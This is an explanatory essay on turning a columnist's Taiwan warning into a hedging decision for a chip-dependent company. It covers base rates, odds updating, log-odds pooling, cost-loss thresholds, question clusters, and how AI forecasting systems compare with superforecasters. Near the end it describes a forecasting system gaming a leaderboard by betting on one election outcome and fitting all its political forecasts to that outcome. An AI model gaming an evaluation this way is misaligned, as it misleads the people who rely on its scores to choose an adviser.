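Next, the company writes down what it would believe if the column didn't exist. Joseph Matveyenko, who won RAND's small forecasting tournament, told RAND that a mentor advised using the base rate as the first forecast and updating from there. No platform has a forecast for the company's exact question, so the company takes forecasts of an invasion or blockade, adjusts them to a one-year deadline, adds some probability for a quarantine, and lowers the result to allow for the chance that chips would keep flowing anyway. Suppose this gives 3%.

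### Updating on the claim

Forecasters read newspapers, so the 3% already reflects the well-known arguments for expecting a war. The column should change it only if it contains something the forecasters didn't know or hadn't thought through. If it does, the company can apply Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if a cut-off is coming) / P(evidence if it isn't)

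Suppose the columnist has learned that several marine insurers are quietly refusing to cover ships bound for Taiwanese ports. The company judges that this would happen before 40% of cut-offs, but in only 5% of years without one. The news is therefore eight times as likely if a cut-off is coming. This raises the odds of a cut-off from 3:97 to 24:97, and the probability from 3% to about 20%.

Most columns contain nothing like that. They interpret public facts, and the company may still think that the columnist's judgement deserves some weight. It can then use weighted log-odds pooling:

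logit(p) = w·logit(p₁) + (1 − w)·logit(p₂)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds used in extremizing, ln(p / (1 − p)). The columnist's probability is p₁, the starting forecast is p₂, and w is the columnist's weight, from 0 to 1. If the company reads the column as a 40% chance of a cut-off and gives it a weight of 0.2, the result is 0.2 × (−0.405) + 0.8 × (−3.476) = −2.862, which converts back to a probability of 5.4%.

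An ordinary weighted average would give 10.4%, but it is barely affected by how small the smaller number is. If the starting forecast had been 0.1% instead of 3%, the ordinary average would still be 8.1%, while log-odds pooling would give 0.4%. Pooling with a low forecast also moves an overconfident claim about a rare event towards the base rate.

In log-odds pooling, a probability of 100% has infinite log-odds, so giving any weight to Oriana Skylar Mastro's "100% chance" would make the pooled forecast 100%. The company has to cap such claims, at 95% for example, before pooling them.

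"Will move against Taiwan" has no agreed numerical meaning, so the table shows three readings of it.

| Columnist's weight | Claim read as 20% | Claim read as 40% | Claim read as 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 12.6% | 26.0% |

Nobody has measured the right weight for a commentator on Taiwan. The company could calculate which weight would have produced the best Brier score if a columnist had given probabilities on a few dozen past questions that forecasters also answered, but hardly any columnist has done that.

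The company can check a weight even without a track record. Giving the 40% reading a weight of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a cut-off by about 1.85, which is right if the columnist is about 1.85 times as likely to write this column in the year before a cut-off as in other years. Someone who predicts war every year would have written it anyway, so the ratio is 1 and the weight should be zero, however well argued the column is.

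A weight between 0 and 0.1 seems about right for a columnist with no scored record and no new evidence. Specialists in lithography or AI test scores may deserve half the weight or more, because they get frequent feedback and have done at least as well as generalists on the few questions that compared them. Matveyenko says that even when new information points to a big change, such as from 20% to 80%, he might move only a third of the way at first to avoid overreacting. Moving a third of the way here would mean 7.9%, which is too far for a column that contains no news.

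### When the hedge is worth its price

A hedge costs C whether or not the cut-off happens. With probability p it avoids a loss of L, so on average it saves p × L. The company should therefore hedge when

p > C / L

The lease costs $60 million and avoids a loss of $1.2 billion, so the threshold for signing is a 5% chance of that loss. The starting forecast of 3% is below it. If the company gives the column a weight of 0.1, it should turn the lease down under any of the three readings of the column. At a weight of 0.3, it should sign under any of them. At 0.2, the choice depends on what the columnist meant.

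The weight at which the column changes the decision is

w* = (logit(C/L) − logit(p₂)) / (logit(p₁) − logit(p₂))

If the column is read as a 40% forecast, the weight needed to justify the lease is 0.17. If the lease cost only $24 million, the threshold would be 2%, and the company should sign based on the starting forecast alone. If it cost $240 million, the threshold would be 20%, and the column would need a weight of more than 0.68. The column matters only when the starting forecast is close to the threshold. A management team that works out C / L before its meeting may find that it has no reason to argue about the column.

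The company may find that its starting forecast is more worth debating than the columnist's weight. Published forecasts about Taiwan differ several-fold. Doubling the starting forecast from 3% to 6% has the same effect as giving the columnist a weight of 0.24, and at 6% the company should have signed without reading the column. Spending an afternoon finding a second forecast is probably more useful than spending it choosing between columnists.

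A small risk can also justify an expensive hedge. Suppose a $120 million lease could save a larger developer from losing $8 billion. The developer's threshold is 1.5%, so a 2% risk justifies the lease, which saves $160 million on average. In 98 years out of 100, the developer will have spent $120 million on capacity it didn't need. Only commentary that lowers its estimate of the risk could change this decision. If a columnist put the risk at 0.5%, the developer would have to give that estimate a weight above 0.21 to decide against the lease.

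L is only the part of the loss that the hedge prevents, which is $1.2 billion in the first example, not $1.5 billion. The lease would also help after an earthquake or a long power cut, so the company should add those risks to p. The dollar value of a loss that would bankrupt the company understates the harm, which is a reason to hedge even when p is somewhat below the threshold.

### What a commentator can offer besides odds

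A commentator who explains how a cut-off would begin can be useful to the company even if their probabilities are worthless, because the 3% forecast doesn't include that explanation.

Suppose the columnist explains why marine insurers would probably withdraw cover before a quarantine, rather than reporting that they already have. On the company's figures, the insurers have about a 6% chance of withdrawing during 2027. The risk of a cut-off rises to 20% if they do and falls to 1.9% if they don't. The company could now wait and sign the lease only if the insurers withdraw, an option it hadn't considered.

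| Plan | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Sign the lease now | −$24 million |
| Never sign | $0 |
| Sign only if insurers withdraw | +$11 million |

The columnist gave no probability, but naming a warning sign made the company about $11 million better off on average. On these figures, though, 60% of cut-offs would come without the sign, leaving the company unprotected. The plan also depends on the lease still being available. Other companies would read the same news, and if the price rose to about four times its current level, waiting would gain nothing. An option to lease later at a fixed price might then be the best thing to buy.

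An explanation of the mechanism can also change L. A quarantine that held up fuel for two months would make the chips late, but a war that destroyed the factories might delay them for years, and the lease would then save far more. A probability of "conflict" doesn't include the size of either loss, but someone who understands chip factories can help estimate both.

Commentators can also raise questions that no platform has asked. Rhodium did this when it questioned whether Beijing would let Nvidia's chips in. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the example of spotting the danger of a coronavirus-style pandemic before anyone had thought to write a question about it. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch writes that in geopolitics and policy "the question itself is often half the battle".

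### Joining scenarios and forecasts

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021), first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020, proposes a way to use both kinds of source. Scenario planners describe several plausible futures, usually without odds, while forecasters give odds, usually on narrow questions. Scoblic and Tetlock want organisations to write the scenarios and then put probabilities on events that would show which scenario is unfolding. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Peter Scoblic, calls groups of testable questions about such events "question clusters".

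For the company in the example, one scenario might be a slow squeeze by China's coast guard and another a quiet year of ordinary military exercises. A cluster for telling them apart could include these questions:

- Will the Chinese coast guard board a fuel tanker bound for Taiwan's main island before 1 July 2027?
- Will at least three large marine insurers stop covering voyages to Taiwan before that date?
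- Will Taiwan's government order power companies to hold more gas in reserve?

Each has a deadline within months or could easily be given one, and each would be much more likely in the squeeze than in the quiet year. But the company shouldn't treat them as independent evidence. A boarding would frighten insurers by itself, so multiplying the odds once for the boarding and again for the insurers would overstate the danger.

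The RAND Forecasting Initiative and Metaculus have since developed a version of the idea. *Integrated strategic forecasting* sets out five steps involving project managers, subject specialists, forecasters and the people who will use the results. It prioritizes factors that are both important to the decision and highly uncertain. This is sensible because learning more about those factors is most likely to change what somebody does. In the example, the insurers are worth watching because their withdrawal would move the risk across the 5% threshold.

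Forecasting and scenario planning may also help the people who take part. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that good scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think through the future together in a structured way. Harford also cites a finding by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

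A serious objection is that questions on forecasting platforms are mostly narrow and short-term. All 297 scored questions in Metaculus's early 2026 tournament concerned events due by May. Matveyenko considers horizons of three to twelve months useful for tactical and operational decisions, but that is too short for a company choosing where to build a data centre that will run until 2040. Chris Adams, who wrote the best-argued forecasts in one month of the same RAND tournament, says that questions about extremely unlikely events often have little practical value, and would rather forecast a trend, such as how many drones Americans will register.

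The developer with $8 billion at stake would act on a 2% risk but not on a 1% risk, so it needs the forecast. Adams is right, though, that a planner learns very little from a forecast that stays at 1% every month. Adams suggests partly addressing this by repeating the same question on a rolling basis, so that a sudden rise stands out.

Question clusters don't fully meet the objection either. They replace one long-term question with several short-term ones, and somebody still has to judge what the short-term answers imply about the long-term outcome. In the example, the result depends entirely on the company's 40% and 5% figures for the insurers, which came from its own reading of commentary. No platform scores judgments of this kind. A company that relies on them should at least write them down, so that it can check later how well its experts chose warning signs.

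### AI systems as a cheap source of forecasts

Until recently, a company with an unusual question had to hire forecasters or rely on questions that forecasting platforms had already asked. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecasting system can answer the company's exact question and dozens of variations on it for much less money.

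Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, built by Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent news, and filters it for relevance. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

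A model that answers from memory does far worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, without search or background information. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the share of questions that resolved as yes as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216. The paper's results on war and diplomacy are too limited to use, because only 34 of those questions came after the cut-off, and two versions of the same Claude model scored 0.102 and 0.229 on them. A planner who asks a chatbot "Will China blockade Taiwan?" with search turned off is getting little more than a base rate.

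The full systems now come close to the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the index 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. The table shows the index figures Harford reported in October 2026 and the corresponding Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
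| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November. By July, sooner than projected, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. On questions from forecasting platforms and markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute says the results are more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

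Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval in which its paid Pro Forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 93% of the time. The Pros had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

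Individual Pros still have an edge. They took the top four places in the summer ranking, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. It also matters which bots a company uses, because averaging in many weak ones makes the forecast worse. A team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12 points.

Bots also do well against the wider crowd. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these systems, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. On Astral Codex Ten's rough scale, where random guessing scores −20 and a perfect forecaster 100, the Metaculus crowd gets 25, the best AI system 30 and professional forecasters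 35. That ordering fits the tournament results, though the summer contest suggests that the gap between the best AI system and professional forecasters is now smaller.

### Reasons to doubt the AI scores

Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The benchmark therefore probably understates what they can do with teamwork and frequent updates. The AI systems have also answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

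This objection is sound for ForecastBench, and the institute concedes that its adjustment gets less reliable over time. In July it promised new superforecaster forecasts for the autumn. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, noting that its Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true of the contests up to mid-2025. But Wilson (2026) published the spring result in September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and the human forecasts in that contest were new. Hatch had already pointed out that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment superforecasters. That is fair, but they are excellent forecasters, and they faced the bots on the same questions.

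A harder problem for a planner is that forecasters can copy market prices. For each of its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price from the platform that the question came from. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting that price as the forecast would score 70.9 on those questions. Of the 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

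The benchmark's own test models, which lack the specialised systems' tools, scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it. The second score is barely better than that of always answering 50%. Cassi's system would surely do better without a price, because it can search the news, but the published scores don't show how much better. This matters to the company in the example because it can read the price for free where a market exists, and needs an AI system mainly for questions that no market covers.

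A Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, found something similar for US interest rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and its explanation for one meeting was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, though it is reporting on its own product.

Many earlier claims that AI matched human forecasters came from backtests, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and try to hide the answers from it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how the answers leak:

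- The choice of questions can reveal them. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she could not have reached that age until 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one dataset were trivial for a similar reason.
- Search engines let later information through. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.
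- Models sometimes know about events after their official training cut-off.

ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid these leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. But Paleka and colleagues describe another way a system can game them, which is to bet on one outcome of an election and make all its political forecasts fit that outcome. Half the time it will do extremely well and may top the ranking, even though a careful system would be a better adviser. A buyer should look for good results over several seasons.

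A forecasting system may also be weak on the subject the company cares about. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models and found that two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek didn't answer nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan, because of censorship in DeepSeek's official service. Anyone asking about Taiwan should check which models a system uses.

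The company might want to know how the risk would change if Washington approved more arms for Taiwan, but forecasts are also weak on conditional questions like this. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the institute is now preparing a better test. Forecasts of AI progress have been poor too. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. This matters for the lease because the $1.2 billion depends on what the company's computing capacity will be worth in 2027, which depends on how fast AI improves.

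Even with these doubts, an AI forecast can be worth adding to the starting estimate. Suppose the company asks a good system its exact question and gets 6%. Pooling that equally with the original 3% gives 4.3%, just under the 5% threshold. Giving the columnist a weight of only about 0.06 would now change the decision, and a weight of 0.1 would raise the pooled forecast to 5.5%, so the company would sign. But the system searches the news and may have used the same column. If so, the 6% already reflects the column, and giving the columnist a separate weight would count it twice. Before signing a $60 million lease because of the columnist's added weight, the company should check the sources behind the forecast or run the question again with the column excluded.
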